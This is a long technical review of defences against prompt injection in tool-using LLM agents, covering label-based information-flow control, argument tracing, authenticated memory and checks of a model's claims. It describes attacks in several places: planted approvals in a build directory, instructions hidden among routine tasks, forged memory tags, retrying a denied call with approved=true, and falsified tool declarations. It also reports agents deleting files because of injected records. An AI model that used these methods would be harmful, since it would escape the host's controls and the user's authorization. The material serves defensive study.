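In *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of a source label. They wrote or adapted 450 tasks in which an agent had to choose a tool and its arguments, and trusted evidence determined the one correct action. They added a statement to each prompt and labelled it as coming from either a trusted current source or an untrusted outside one. The statement either supported the correct action or competed with it by pointing to a different tool or value.

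Changing the mark from trusted to untrusted changed the action in 1.7% of supporting cases and 5.4% of competing cases, averaged over five open-weight models. The low figure for supporting statements is unsurprising, because they point to the right answer whoever made them. The figure for competing statements is harder to read. A model that paid no attention to sources would score close to zero, but so would a model whose other evidence was so strong that the extra statement never mattered. The error rates help to tell these apart:

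| Statement added to the prompt | Wrong actions |
|---|---|
| None | 6.7% |
| Competing, marked untrusted | 9.5% |
| Competing, marked trusted | 12.2% |

Switching the label on competing text to "untrusted" removed roughly half of the additional errors. It turned 4.0% of actions from wrong to right and 1.2% from right to wrong. A model that fully disregarded untrusted text would have kept its error rate at 6.7%, so these models used the label, but unauthorized text still influenced them.

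These prompts included a written policy on which sources had authority. Without it, the error rate with untrusted competitors rose from 9.5% to 14.9%, though one of the five models, DeepSeek-V2-Lite, did about as well with or without the policy.

Untrusted text sometimes affects a model's answer only when better evidence is missing. In one task, the user had authorized two bags for a flight, but an outdated preference listed four. Qwen3-4B answered two. When Liao and colleagues removed the user's authorization, it answered four, and when they also removed the old preference, it answered two again. A request to "clear out the old build folders" resembles the case where only the old preference remained, because the user named no path that would conflict with one in a stray file.

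The researchers marked the source with a line of ordinary text instead of a role marker, and they deliberately mixed good and bad evidence. The rates in this study therefore do not predict how often a deployed agent would go wrong.

### How far newer models resist

Many of the models in these studies are older or smaller than those in current products, which resist most planted commands. In OpenAI's August 2026 results, GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which a user tries to override higher-priority instructions, and 3.77% of indirect attacks, which arrive through a tool (TechRepublic, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*). OpenAI reported in October that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the tests are comparable, the failure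 rate for indirect attacks fell from 3.77% to 2.87%.

The Decoder reports that no attack succeeded against browser agents running Anthropic's Opus 5 in 129 test scenarios with the company's own software. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers given 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against Opus 4.8.

Low rates like these could mean that the model perceives the source or that it recognizes the attack. Some of Leong's results suggest that the models recognize the attack, at least slightly older models under the permissive prompt. GPT-5.5 ignored a notice full of conspicuous claims of authority in all 119 trials, but deleted the files in 84% of trials when a calm request made no such claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted three of four reworded attacks but followed the fourth, which hid the instruction among routine tasks, in 69% of trials.

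Changing the model's architecture may do more. Shilov, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Heads of Security*, have the host mark every token as trusted, untrusted or part of the template. They then modify the attention heads, the components through which a model draws information from earlier tokens. If *sⱼ* is a head's usual score for token *j*, the head gives that token the weight

*aⱼ* = *γⱼ* exp(*sⱼ*) / Σₖ *γₖ* exp(*sₖ*),

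where *γ* is a learned gate between 0 and 1 that depends on how the host marked the token. A gate near 0 stops one head from reading untrusted text, while other heads can go on reading it. The model can then summarize a web page without following the instructions in it.

Shilov and colleagues also trained another model to write successful attacks. The best attacks succeeded 97% of the time against the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, 85% after a leading defence based on fine-tuning, and 10% with the gates. GPT-5.6 Luna stopped every attack in a fixed set but only 64% of those from an attacker trained against it, so a perfect score on a fixed set can overstate how well a model resists attacks. On the role probes of Ye and colleagues, the gated model recognized tool output more accurately and planted commands had lower Userness, so better source marking can improve how well a model identifies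 where text came from.

Attackers with full access to the model still got past the gates, although they needed about three times as much computation. The gates also reduced the share of tasks that Llama-3.3-70B completed when there was no attack, from 33.7% to 18.3% on one set of agent tasks.

*On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, a theoretical paper from 2026, argues that a model cannot prevent every injection if it processes instructions and data through the same representations and its architecture does not enforce a separation between them. The argument does not set a minimum failure rate, so it does not conflict with the recent results.

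### A claim that reaches the model only as text

Even if this work succeeds completely, and the model correctly identifies the line in `/srv/builds` about the administrator's approval as file content, it still cannot tell whether the administrator approved anything. The file could read the same in either case. If the rest of the prompt is also the same, the model is equally likely to propose the deletion whether or not the approval exists. Leong makes a similar point about agent memory, where whoever writes a record also writes any claim of authority inside it. Leong therefore puts the check in a monitor outside the model.

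Bayes' rule shows how much such a sentence is worth:

P(approved | text) / P(not approved | text) = [P(text | approved) / P(text | not approved)] × P(approved) / P(not approved).

The sentence is strong evidence only if it would rarely appear without a real approval. If anybody can write to the directory, it might appear nearly as often without an approval as with one, and the term in square brackets is then close to 1. A more capable model can estimate that term more accurately, but it cannot make the sentence better evidence the way restricting write access would.

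Text in the user's role has a related weakness because a model may have written it, as the invented user turns showed. Shilov and colleagues note that their method does not decide which sources to trust or what the user has authorized. In their typical setup, the host marks the model's own output as trusted. If the acting model wrote `approved=true` in one turn, the gates would treat it as trusted in the next.

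*When Context Gets Root* (2026) points out that developers train models to give more weight to text with a privileged label, which makes correct labelling a security requirement. If a host labels a model's sentence as the user's, the error will therefore do more damage with a model that respects roles than with one that ignores them.

A model can look for better evidence by calling a tool that searches the administrator's approval records. A genuine result would be much stronger evidence than a sentence in a file, but that strength would come from the records system, which the gate can query without the model.

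## How the host records where a value came from

The host can record where text came from more reliably than a model can infer it, because every message, file and tool result passes through the host before a model reads it. Recording the origin is harder when a model has read several sources and written something new, such as `path="/srv/builds"` or a verdict of "safe". The host cannot determine which sources shaped the new text, so it needs a rule for what to record.

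### Integrity labels

Information-flow control, a branch of computer security, supplies such a rule. It labels data and updates the labels whenever a program combines the data. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) applies it to agents through a system named FIDES. Microsoft now offers FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents.

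The simplest version has two integrity labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted. They form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a definite combination, called their join and written ⊔. Here T is below U, so

T ⊔ T = T,  T ⊔ U = U,  U ⊔ U = U.

Each output takes the join of the labels of everything that went into it:

ℓ(output) = ℓ(input₁) ⊔ ℓ(input₂) ⊔ … ⊔ ℓ(inputₙ).

FIDES gives each output the lowest integrity label among its inputs. It counts every message in a model's context as an input, because nobody can reliably work out which ones the model used. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks the labels. Under the basic policy, a tool with serious consequences runs only if the call and all its arguments are labeled T (trusted).

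Suppose a reviewing model reads its instructions, the user's request and a text file from `/srv/builds`, and then writes "safe". The instructions and the request are T. Anyone with write access to the directory could have written the file, so it is U. Therefore

ℓ("safe") = T ⊔ T ⊔ U = U.

The verdict has no higher integrity than the file, because the file's author may have worded it to produce that verdict. A gate that requires T therefore cannot count the verdict as a reason to allow the deletion. A more capable reviewer would not change the label, because the label depends on what could have influenced the verdict, not on how likely that influence is. The gate can still act on a verdict of "unsafe", since the tighten-only rule lets an untrusted signal make the gate stricter.

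Removing untrusted text from the reviewer's input may not solve the problem. Claude Code's auto mode strips out tool results before its classifier reads a session, but the classifier still reads the proposed call. If the acting model had read the stray file before writing that call, both the call and the verdict are U. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, in which the host finds the messages that influenced a response and regenerates it from those alone. But the call can't be left out of a reviewer's input, because it is what the reviewer has to judge.

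### What a trusted label leaves out

A T label means that no untrusted text could have influenced a value, though the value need not have come from the user. FIDES defends against attackers who plant text in outside data, and it treats the user's messages and the developer's instructions as trusted.

If the acting model proposes the deletion straight after reading the user's request, before it has opened any file, its whole context is T. The values `/srv/builds`, `LOW` and `true` are therefore also T, and the call satisfies the policy. The labels correctly record that no outsider influenced the approval value, but the user never approved the deletion. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges that labels can replace a person's approval as a defence against attacks, but not against a model that misinterprets its task.

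A richer lattice could close the gap. Costa and colleagues describe a version in which a label is the set of everyone who might have written the data, and the join is the union of the sets. They use it for people, but a host could also list the acting model as a writer:

ℓ(request) = {user},  ℓ(approved) = {user} ∪ {model} = {user, model}.

The gate could then accept `path` with the label {user, model}, because choosing a path is part of the model's job, but require exactly {user} for `approved`. No value the model writes could meet that requirement, so the approval would have to arrive some other way, such as through the host's own dialog.

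### Hiding untrusted text from the planning model

Under the basic rule, one untrusted file makes everything the model writes afterwards untrusted. FIDES sometimes avoids this by hiding tool results from the model. When a result has a worse label than the current context, the host stores it in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can pass that name to another tool, and the host fills in the content when the tool runs.

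An agent could use this to forward a text file to the user without reading it. The decision to send the message would be T, and the message would be U. A policy could allow that combination while still requiring a trusted recipient.

But many tasks, such as identifying old builds, require the agent to learn something about the content of hidden variables. FIDES therefore provides an isolated model that has no tools and answers questions about these variables. The planning model specifies the form of the answer, and the software that generates the answer enforces it. Costa and colleagues rank these forms by how much information they can carry, from yes/no answers to choices from a fixed list to free text. A policy may let a yes/no answer drawn from untrusted text affect a consequential action, because the text can then contribute only one bit.

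One bit is too little to carry an instruction to email the source code to a stranger, but it is enough to answer "Is this deletion safe?", and the attacker may need only that answer. If the agent asks one such question about each of ten folders, the answers together select one of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of folders to delete. Restricting the answers stops new instructions from reaching the planning model but does not make the answers true, so a gate should not release an action on a one-word "safe" just because the answer is short. Costa and colleagues left restricted answers out of their benchmark tests because most of the tasks did not need them, so their results do not show how well this exception works.

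CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, separates planning from outside data more strictly. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) describes CaMeL's design. One model turns the user's request into a short program, which a restricted interpreter runs. A second, isolated model converts untrusted text into structured values. The interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and uses the tags to restrict tool calls.

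According to Kolluri and colleagues, CaMeL's plan cannot depend on what the tools return. FIDES is more flexible, because its planning model may choose to read a hidden variable and accept a U label from then on. In either system, a file in `/srv/builds` could still corrupt a value that the plan uses, but in CaMeL it could not add a step.

### Endorsement

A host sometimes has good reason to trust data that arrived with a U label. Deliberately relabeling that data T is called endorsement. The counterpart for secrets is declassification, which releases data that the labels would otherwise keep private. An attacker who could trigger either one could bypass the labels.

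Robust declassification is the requirement that untrusted data must not influence the decision to release something. Endorsement needs the same safeguard:

endorse(*x*) is allowed only if ℓ(decision to endorse *x*) = T.

Costa and colleagues achieve a form of robust declassification with a policy that lets an agent send out private data only if it made that decision in a trusted context. Under this policy, a user can have the agent email a confidential report to a client, but a web page the agent has read cannot trigger the same email.

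Suppose `/srv/builds` contains a list of the releases that customers still run, and anybody on the team can edit it. The user can open the list, check it and endorse it. The acting model cannot endorse it for the user by reading it and writing that it looks reliable. The model's opinion is U, like the "safe" verdict, because the list may have caused that opinion.

Kolluri and colleagues built Prudentia, an agent based on FIDES that can ask the user to endorse the contents of a hidden variable before the model reads it. In their example, an email contains a to-do list with ten items, each of which needs a consequential tool call. If the agent reads the email without an endorsement, its context becomes untrusted and the user has to approve all ten calls. Endorsing the email first replaces those ten approvals with one decision.

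The user makes that decision before seeing any of the ten calls, and it covers everything in the email, including any instruction planted among the items. The tests of Prudentia assume that users judge such requests correctly, and they do not address how to design the dialog so that an attacker cannot control what the user sees. Prudentia has no equivalent option for calls that release secrets, which users approve one at a time, because whether a release is appropriate depends heavily on the situation.

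Developers can also endorse data by accident. In Microsoft's framework, a tool's developer can declare that all its output is trusted, and the declaration overrides the join. Microsoft recommends this for tools that fetch data, but not for tools that transform already labelled data. A developer who wraps a reviewing model in a tool and declares the tool's output trusted endorses every verdict the model will give, including any that planted text produces. The framework's own isolated model doesn't have this problem, because all its answers carry the untrusted label.

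### Tracing each argument

Labels follow everything that might have influenced a value, which makes them cautious. ToolFence instead looks for the place where each value appears. When a model has to review a proposed call, ToolFence's controller, a piece of ordinary software, gives it one of three marks for each argument:

- "user" if the value occurs word for word in the user's request
- "tool", with the tool's name, if the value was copied from that tool's output
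- "model" if the value occurs in neither

For the call in the build-folder example, the marks would be as follows:

| Argument | Where its text occurs | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| `path="/srv/builds"` | In a directory listing, if the listing gives full paths | tool |
| `path="/srv/builds"` | Nowhere, if the listing gives only `builds` and the model adds `/srv/` | model |
| `risk="LOW"` | Nowhere | model |
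| `approved=true` | Nowhere | model |

ToolFence accepts a "tool" mark as support only if the user asked the agent to get that kind of value from that source. A request to "pay the bill in this file" covers an account number the agent finds there. "Clear out the old build folders" doesn't name a source, so the path has no support even if the agent got it from a listing. A "model" mark on a sensitive argument is normally a reason to refuse. If ToolFence applies its rules as written, it should stop this deletion.

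In ToolFence, before the agent starts work, an isolated model reads only the user's request and a vetted list of tools, and writes a set of permissions. Each permission names a tool, limits how often the agent may use it, and specifies where each sensitive argument must come from. Ordinary code then compares every call with the permissions, and a model reviews only the calls that no permission covers.

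### Where matching fails

Matching text is a poor way to tell how the model arrived at a value. If the user writes "the builds directory under srv" and the model correctly writes `/srv/builds`, that string does not occur in the request, so the host marks it "model" even though the user determined the value. ToolFence's instructions make an exception when the request clearly determines a value in some other way, but a reviewing model has to decide whether it does, so the host again relies on a model's judgment.

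Computed values cause the same problem. If a user asks on December 5, 2026 to remove builds more than 90 days old, the request implies a cut-off of `2026-09-06`, but that date appears in neither the request nor a file. Totals, currency conversions and paths joined from two parts also have no match in either place.

Coincidental matches are more dangerous because they make a value look better supported than it is. The word `true` appears in a lot of tool output, such as a listing that records whether each entry is a directory, so a plain text search could mark `approved=true` as copied from a tool. A request can also mention a path only to exclude it. If the user writes "but leave `/srv/builds/current` alone", the path in a call to delete `/srv/builds/current` still matches the request word for word. ToolFence's permissions provide some protection here because a value must match the one attached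 to that particular action, but this depends on the model that writes the permissions interpreting the sentence correctly.

Even a correct mark may reflect an attacker's choice. Li and colleagues assembled 285 unauthorized calls and applied ToolFence's checks in sequence. Checking the tool stopped 31 calls, and checking the source of the arguments stopped another 23. Checks on the order of steps and the number of uses stopped 226, a category the researchers had deliberately enlarged with their own test cases. The remaining 5 calls all came from one banking task, where the user's request gave the attacker's account number as that of the user's "new landlord". The "user" mark was accurate, but no check of origins can reveal that somebody deceived the user. A colleague who told the user that everything in `/srv/builds` was obsolete could get that path into the request in the same way.

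Despite these gaps, checking arguments adds a good deal of protection. Li and colleagues ran a test with Llama 3.3-70B that combined planted tool output with poisoned memory. Attacks succeeded 5.1% of the time against the full system and 24.0% of the time without the argument checks. Most of the difference comes from attacks that use a permitted tool with a different recipient, account or file, which a list of allowed tools cannot stop.

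### Influence through denied actions

A denied call returns no data for the host to label or match, but the model can learn from the denial. *Causality Laundering* (Chinaei, 2026) gives an example in which planted text tells an agent to read a protected password file. The host refuses because the agent lacks permission, and the agent then emails an outsider that the file exists. None of the file's contents reached the email, so the host has no record connecting the two calls.

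If the host rejects `delete_dir` with the message "approval missing", the model may repeat the call with `approved=true`, because the message reveals which value the gate checks. Explaining refusals is still useful, since it helps the agent find a safer approach. If the gate accepts approvals only through the user's own channel, the host can explain refusals without making the gate easier to bypass.

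Chinaei's monitor, ARM, keeps a graph of calls, results and denials. It ranks data on five levels, from lowest to highest: tool descriptions, untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, user input and system instructions. A call takes the lowest level of any data it depends on, directly or indirectly. ARM also links each denied call to the next call and treats that link as grounds for blocking.

Chinaei compared ARM with a simple matching check in three hand-built scenarios. ARM blocked all three attacks, and the matching check missed them all. In one scenario, a formatting tool rewrote text from an untrusted email before the agent sent it on. The matching check matched the text to the formatting tool's output and stopped there, while ARM traced it back to the email. Each decision took less than a millisecond because no language model was involved.

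The three scenarios were built to show the differences between two methods, so they cannot show how often ARM would block harmless work. ARM links a denial to the next call by timing alone, so it can block an unrelated call that follows a denial and miss a leak that passes through several later calls. Chinaei acknowledges both problems.

### Authenticated records

Labels and marks are useful only while they stay attached to the right data. An agent's memory may sit in a database for weeks, or reach the host through another service, and somebody could alter a record or insert a new one in the meantime. A message authentication code (MAC) lets the host detect this. The host computes a short tag from the record and a secret key:

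tag = MAC(key, content ‖ time ‖ nonce),

where ‖ joins the parts together and the nonce is a value that the host accepts only once. When the record comes back, the host computes the tag again and compares the two. Without the key, nobody can feasibly produce a matching tag for a new or altered record.

A valid tag proves that somebody with the key tagged this exact record. The host can use the time and the nonce to reject old copies. The tag does not prove that the record is true or that its author is allowed to authorize a deletion. If somebody deletes a record, the host cannot detect this from the individual tags on the remaining records.

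The same key creates and checks tags, so any program that can check a tag can also forge one. If the acting model could read the key from a configuration file, it could run a short script to tag the sentence "The owner approved this deletion". A tool that tagged whatever text the model supplied would allow the same forgery, even if the key stayed hidden. The host has to keep the key in a process that the agent's tools cannot reach, and tag only what arrives through channels the host controls.

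Leong built a monitor of this kind and tested it with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The monitor checked each record before a model saw it. It also checked each deletion against a permission that covered one directory and that the model could neither see nor change. Allowed deletions ran on real files, and Leong compared the directory before and after each trial.

| Situation | Trials | Result |
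|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, outdated, reused or unsigned record | 750 | The monitor rejected every record |
| Valid record asks for a deletion, no permission exists | 150 | 123 attempts, none succeeded |
| Valid record asks for a deletion outside the permitted directory | 108 | 83 attempts aimed outside it, none succeeded |
| Valid record asks for a deletion inside the permitted directory | 42 | Files deleted in 31 trials |
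| Owner has approved a deletion inside the permitted directory | 150 | Files deleted in 120 trials |
| Request to list or archive files | 150 | No files deleted |

The monitor removed nothing outside the permitted directory in any of the 1,350 trials. That total overstates the strength of the result, because 750 of the trials had bad records and ended before any model ran. The 83 attempts to delete something outside that directory are more informative. Leong describes the test as a check that the code works correctly, not as an estimate of how it would perform against an attacker who adapts.

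In 34 of the test's 83 attempts, the path went through a symbolic link, an entry inside the permitted directory that points somewhere else. A check that compared only the text of the paths would have allowed all 34. The monitor resolved each link before checking the path, and blocked them all. If `/srv/builds/latest` were a link to the release that customers are running, a gate that compared only text would make the same mistake. In a separate set of attacks, the monitor accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future, a bug that Leong then fixed.

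The 31 deletions inside the permitted directory are another example of the confused deputy problem. In each case, the record came from a source that the monitor had good reason to accept, and the host had already permitted deletions in that directory. But the record's content came from an attacker, and the user had not asked for the deletion. When Leong reran the trials with a higher limit on output length, induced deletions rose to 36 of 42 and owner-approved deletions to 144 of 150.

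The same could happen in `/srv/builds` if the build server tags its own reports. An attacker who gets a sentence into a build log would also get it into a correctly tagged report. If the host lets the agent delete anything under `/srv/builds`, neither the tag nor the permission would stop the agent from acting on that sentence.

### Lost tasks and extra prompts

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments, along with planted instructions. Costa and colleagues counted 152 successful attacks on a simple GPT-4o agent and none once the host tracked sources and enforced labels. They had marked as untrusted exactly the data fields that the attacks use, so the result shows that enforcement works when the labels are right, but it doesn't show whether developers will label fields correctly.

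Without attacks, the simple agent completed 93.3% of the Slack tasks. Enforcing labels reduced this to 20.0%, and FIDES, with its hidden variables and isolated model, raised it to 47.6%. Some losses are unavoidable because many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the labels are supposed to prevent.

Li and colleagues published a more recent comparison in November 2026, using the model Qwen3-max on AgentDojo:

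| Defence | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.3% | 21.2% | 1× |
| CaMeL | 43.1% | 0% | 12.95× |
| ToolFence | 64.3% | 0% | 1.63× |

Li and colleagues designed ToolFence and adapted CaMeL to their own test setup, so an independent comparison might be less favourable to ToolFence. Both systems did worse on AgentLAB, a benchmark whose attacks spread a false justification across several records. These attacks succeeded 29.4% of the time against ToolFence and 35.2% of the time against CaMeL.

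Kolluri and colleagues argue that such comparisons understate the value of labels. An undefended agent in a benchmark acts freely, whereas deployed agents commonly ask a person before they do anything consequential. A fairer measure would count how often each agent has to ask. They define TCR@*k* as the share of tasks that an agent completes with at most *k* requests to the user, so TCR@0 covers the tasks it completes without asking at all. On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, they found:

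| Agent | TCR@0 | Requests to the user, all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Asks only when labels require it | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | About 17 |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed 19.2 requests and FIDES 36.8, though Prudentia completed slightly fewer tasks overall (73.2% against 75.7%). On WASP, a benchmark for browser agents, Prudentia resisted every attack and needed no requests. WASP's tasks are posting a comment or upvoting a post, so the agent never needs to read untrusted text.

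Fewer approval requests should help, because people approve them so readily. But in these figures, a request counts as unnecessary whenever the call satisfies the label policy, even if the call is based on a misread instruction. If the acting model guessed `/srv/builds` from the user's message alone, only the first of the four agents in the table would ask before deleting it.

The main problem in longer sessions is that untrusted labels spread. Microsoft warns that once an untrusted item enters the context, the rest of the run is untrusted unless the developer explicitly drops the item. An agent that opens one stray text file in `/srv/builds` may then need approval for every later deletion, including ones the user clearly requested. The framework's approval request shows the user the tool and the label that caused the block, but not a full account of where the label came from.

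Labels also take work to maintain, which may be why few products use them. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian found trust labelling in 8 of the 59 papers they surveyed and in none of 21 production systems, as of April 2026. They attribute this partly to the effort required and partly to users not naturally thinking in terms of trust levels and data flows. Microsoft's framework leaves the labelling to developers rather than users, and treats output from an unlabelled tool as untrusted by default. A developer who forgets a label is therefore more likely to cause an unnecessary approval request than an unsafe action.

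## Checking the model's claims against facts the host holds

An integrity label records where a value came from, but a trusted source can still supply the wrong value. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send a summary to "my manager". If the agent picks someone else's address from trusted material, the address passes a check of its origin. To catch the mistake, the host needs its own record of what the user authorized. With that record, the host can also use what the model writes about its own actions, because it can check each statement against the record.

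### Typed claims

Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents*, have the acting model fill in a form for every tool call. The host treats each field as a claim and compares it with a fact that it holds independently:

| What the model states | What the host compares it with | If they disagree |
|---|---|---|
| The kind of task | The intent certificate, a record of the operations, targets and limits that the user's request covers | Deny |
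| The tool | The host's tool registry and the list of tools allowed for this task | Deny |
| The targets and the size of the effect | The call itself and the intent certificate | Deny |
| The policy rules that apply | The current policy | Deny if a rule is wrong, review if it is missing |
| Untrusted material in the model's context | The host's record of that material | Deny if the model leaves it out |
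| Fingerprints of the request, policy and call | The current versions | Deny if one is out of date |
| The risk | The host's own rating | Review if the model's rating is lower |
| How uncertain the model is | Nothing | High uncertainty leads to review, low uncertainty has no effect |
| A summary in ordinary prose | Nothing | No effect |

If the host's own fact is missing, the model's statement cannot replace it, and the call goes to review. The form has no field for the model to state that the user approved the call.

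Zhu and Wang rank the outcomes from allow to review to deny, and the strictest result among the fields decides the claim check. The host combines this with its other controls in the same way:

*d* = max(*d*₀, *d*₁, *d*₂),

where *d*₀ is the result of the ordinary permission rules, *d*₁ that of the claim check and *d*₂ that of any controls on the effect, such as a dry run. This applies the tighten-only rule to a whole form, so no claim can turn a denial into permission.

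For anything the host can count, such as records or money, the claim has to lie between two other numbers:

*b*(payload) ≤ *b*(claim) ≤ *b*(intent).

The payload is what the call would do, and the intent is what the user's request covers. The model's claim may slightly exceed what the call needs, but it may not exceed what the user asked for.

### Forty folders

Suppose `/srv/builds` holds 40 folders and the intent certificate covers 12 of them. The acting model proposes to delete the whole directory and enters 40 folders and a risk of LOW on the form. The path is a single string, so the host has to list the directory itself to count the folders the call would remove.

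| | In the call | Claimed by the model | In the host's records | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Delete | Delete | Delete | Match |
| Folders | 40 | 40 | 12 | Deny |
| Risk | – | LOW | HIGH | Review |

The first half of the bound holds, since 40 ≤ 40, but the second half fails, since 40 is greater than 12. The result is a denial, regardless of the milder result for risk. If the model had claimed 12 folders for the same call, the first half would have failed instead.

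If the model had narrowed the call to 12 folders and claimed 12, both halves would hold. The call would still go to review despite the model's LOW rating, because that rating is below the host's and the host sends every high-risk tool to review anyway. The host also compares the targets by name, because the count could match even if the call listed the wrong folders, such as the 12 newest.

The host could have stopped the 40-folder call without a form by comparing the call directly with the certificate. A claim is useful when it disagrees with the call, because the model may have misunderstood what the call does. A claim also gives an auditor something specific to check afterwards. Zhu and Wang did not test a gate that ignores the model's claims and compares calls only with the host's facts, so their results do not show how much the claims contribute.

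### What the tests measured

Zhu and Wang wrote 136 scenarios, made up of eight tasks (one of them deleting records) in 17 versions each. In 96 scenarios, the form or the call contradicts a fact that the host holds. Another 32 have something uncertain or incomplete, and the last eight are correct. Weaker versions of the gate admitted many of the contradictions:

| What the gate checks | Contradictions admitted |
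|---|---|
| The model gave some reason | 60 of 96 |
| The form is complete and well formed | 55 of 96 |
| The form agrees with the call on tool, operation, target and size | 35 of 96 |
| The form and the call agree with the host's records | 0 of 96 |

Requiring a properly structured form was barely better than accepting any sentence. The first version stopped 36 contradictions only because it sent every high-risk tool call for review, regardless of what the model wrote. The full gate matched the expected result in all 136 scenarios. It allowed five of the eight correct calls and sent the other three for review because of their risk or the policy.

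These are conformance tests. The expected results come from the same specification as the gate, so a perfect score shows that the program follows its specification. This is useful because a gate can easily behave in unintended ways. For example, a malformed form might send a call to review when the policy had already denied it, and Zhu and Wang checked that this does not happen. But the tests cannot show that the rules are sufficient or that the host's facts are right. They also do not show how often real agents make such errors, or how much legitimate work would end up in review.

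In a test on banking tasks adapted from AgentDojo, all four versions of the gate stopped all 12 attack proposals, because the tools involved were high-risk and always needed review. The full gate denied the proposals instead of sending them to review. This meant a person didn't have to recognize the attack, but it blocked nothing that would otherwise have run.

Zhu and Wang also had four models fill in the form twice for each of 12 tasks, using Nvidia's hosted service. The gate's result matched the expected result for 71 of the 96 initial forms. After the models received feedback and tried again, the number of matches fell to 66, with eight forms getting worse and three getting better. When the models had to repair a form with a planted defect, the gate's result matched in 19 of 32 cases. A later version of the gate, applied to the saved forms, produced 70, 65 and 17 matches, respectively.

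Agreement varied widely between models. GPT-OSS 120B and Qwen3 Next 80B agreed on all 24 first attempts. Nemotron 3 Nano 30B agreed on 7, mostly because the host could not parse its forms. DeepSeek V4 Flash agreed on 16, and the service failed to return an answer for the other 8. The gate never allowed the call in 64 attempts where it should have been denied, so bad forms led to needless reviews instead of unsafe actions. The prompt had given the models the correct facts, so these figures mainly measure whether a model can copy facts into a form, which is easier than working them out.

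Both researchers belong to Accentrust, which maintains the OpenPort software that the check plugs into, and they have not released their code.

### An accurate label is not a permission

A model's claim can be correct without authorizing the model to act on it. Sabbaghziarani, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Label Agreement Does Not Measure Authorization*, separated correctness from authorization in an agent that prepares brain-imaging datasets for analysis. In each of 230 cases, the agent had to label an item, such as a table column, and decide whether to accept the label, repair a problem, abstain or pass the case to a person. For example, an agent can correctly label the column `Dx` "diagnosis" and still have no basis for using its codes, because no record states whether 0 or 1 means schizophrenia.

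Each case came with a proposal from an earlier step, which the agent was supposed to check. The researchers ran every case twice, first hiding the proposal and then showing it:

| | Gemma4-12B, hidden | Gemma4-12B, shown | Qwen3-4B, hidden | Qwen3-4B, shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label matches the reference | 85.7% | 87.0% | 60.0% | 72.6% |
| Action matches the reference | 40.9% | 83.0% | 26.5% | 37.4% |
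| Agent commits without enough evidence | 37.8% | 19.1% | 20.0% | 35.2% |

Gemma's labels hardly changed, but its choice of action improved greatly. Qwen's labels got better, but it also committed without enough evidence far more often. A developer who tracked only label accuracy would have missed Gemma's improvement and misread the change in Qwen. Some of Gemma's improvement was inevitable, because an agent cannot reject a proposal it has not seen. The models are also small, and the reference answers come from fixed rules instead of expert judgment.

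A gate that requires authorization as well as accuracy can block correct decisions. When the researchers put a gate in front of Gemma's decisions, it blocked the diagnosis codes for one dataset because the evidence was incomplete. This left all 157 of the dataset's rows unusable, even though the blocked codes matched the labels in use on every row. A gate may similarly stop an agent from deleting an obsolete folder because the user's request does not cover it.

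### Facts that the tool's supplier wrote

In the example with 40 folders, the host rated `delete_dir` HIGH. Zhu and Wang assume that such ratings come from a separately controlled registry, because an attacker may be able to alter the descriptions the model sees. Many hosts have no such registry and rely on the tool supplier's labels.

Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), part of the July 2026 revision of the standard, gives the current rule on these labels, which is that "clients MUST consider tool annotations to be untrusted unless they come from trusted servers". "Clients" here are the hosts' connections to tools, and "servers" are the suppliers' programs. The documentation for the protocol's C# toolkit, Model Context Protocol's *Class ToolAnnotations*, goes further and tells clients never to base decisions about using a tool on annotations from untrusted servers. Taken literally,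 this would rule out even the safe use of such labels, which is to show an extra dialog when a supplier marks a tool destructive.

Both texts leave the host to decide which servers to trust. According to a March 2026 post by Model Context Protocol, most clients trust a server because the user installed it. A user who installs a file-management server therefore vouches for its "read-only" labels, probably without having seen them. The specification also lets a server change its list of tools later. The post distinguishes hints from contracts and recommends putting any safeguard that depends on a label being true in the authorization layer, the transport or the runtime.

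Iyer and Babu (2026), in *The Gate Is Only as Honest as Its Contracts*, tested what happens when suppliers' declarations are false. The gate in their tests hides dangerous tools from the model so that the model cannot call them. For each tool, the gate reads a declaration of what the tool needs before it can run, what it produces, how risky it is and what authorization it requires. It plans the lowest-cost sequence of tools that reaches the user's goal and shows the model only the next tool in that sequence, provided any necessary authorization exists.

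The researchers tried to expose eight dangerous tools in a registry of 100, using a simulated agent that obeys every planted instruction. Falsifying both what a tool needs and what it produces worked every time, because the dangerous tool then appeared to be the shortest route to the goal. Falsifying only the risk label worked for a quarter of the tools in one test. It never worked in another test, where the dangerous tool was unrelated to the user's goal, so the gate never checked its risk.

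This order of importance depends on the gate's design. A host that skips the confirmation dialog for "read-only" tools has no planning step, so an attacker needs only a false label. If the gate does plan, a supplier would do more damage by declaring that `delete_dir` produces "a list of old builds" than by rating it LOW.

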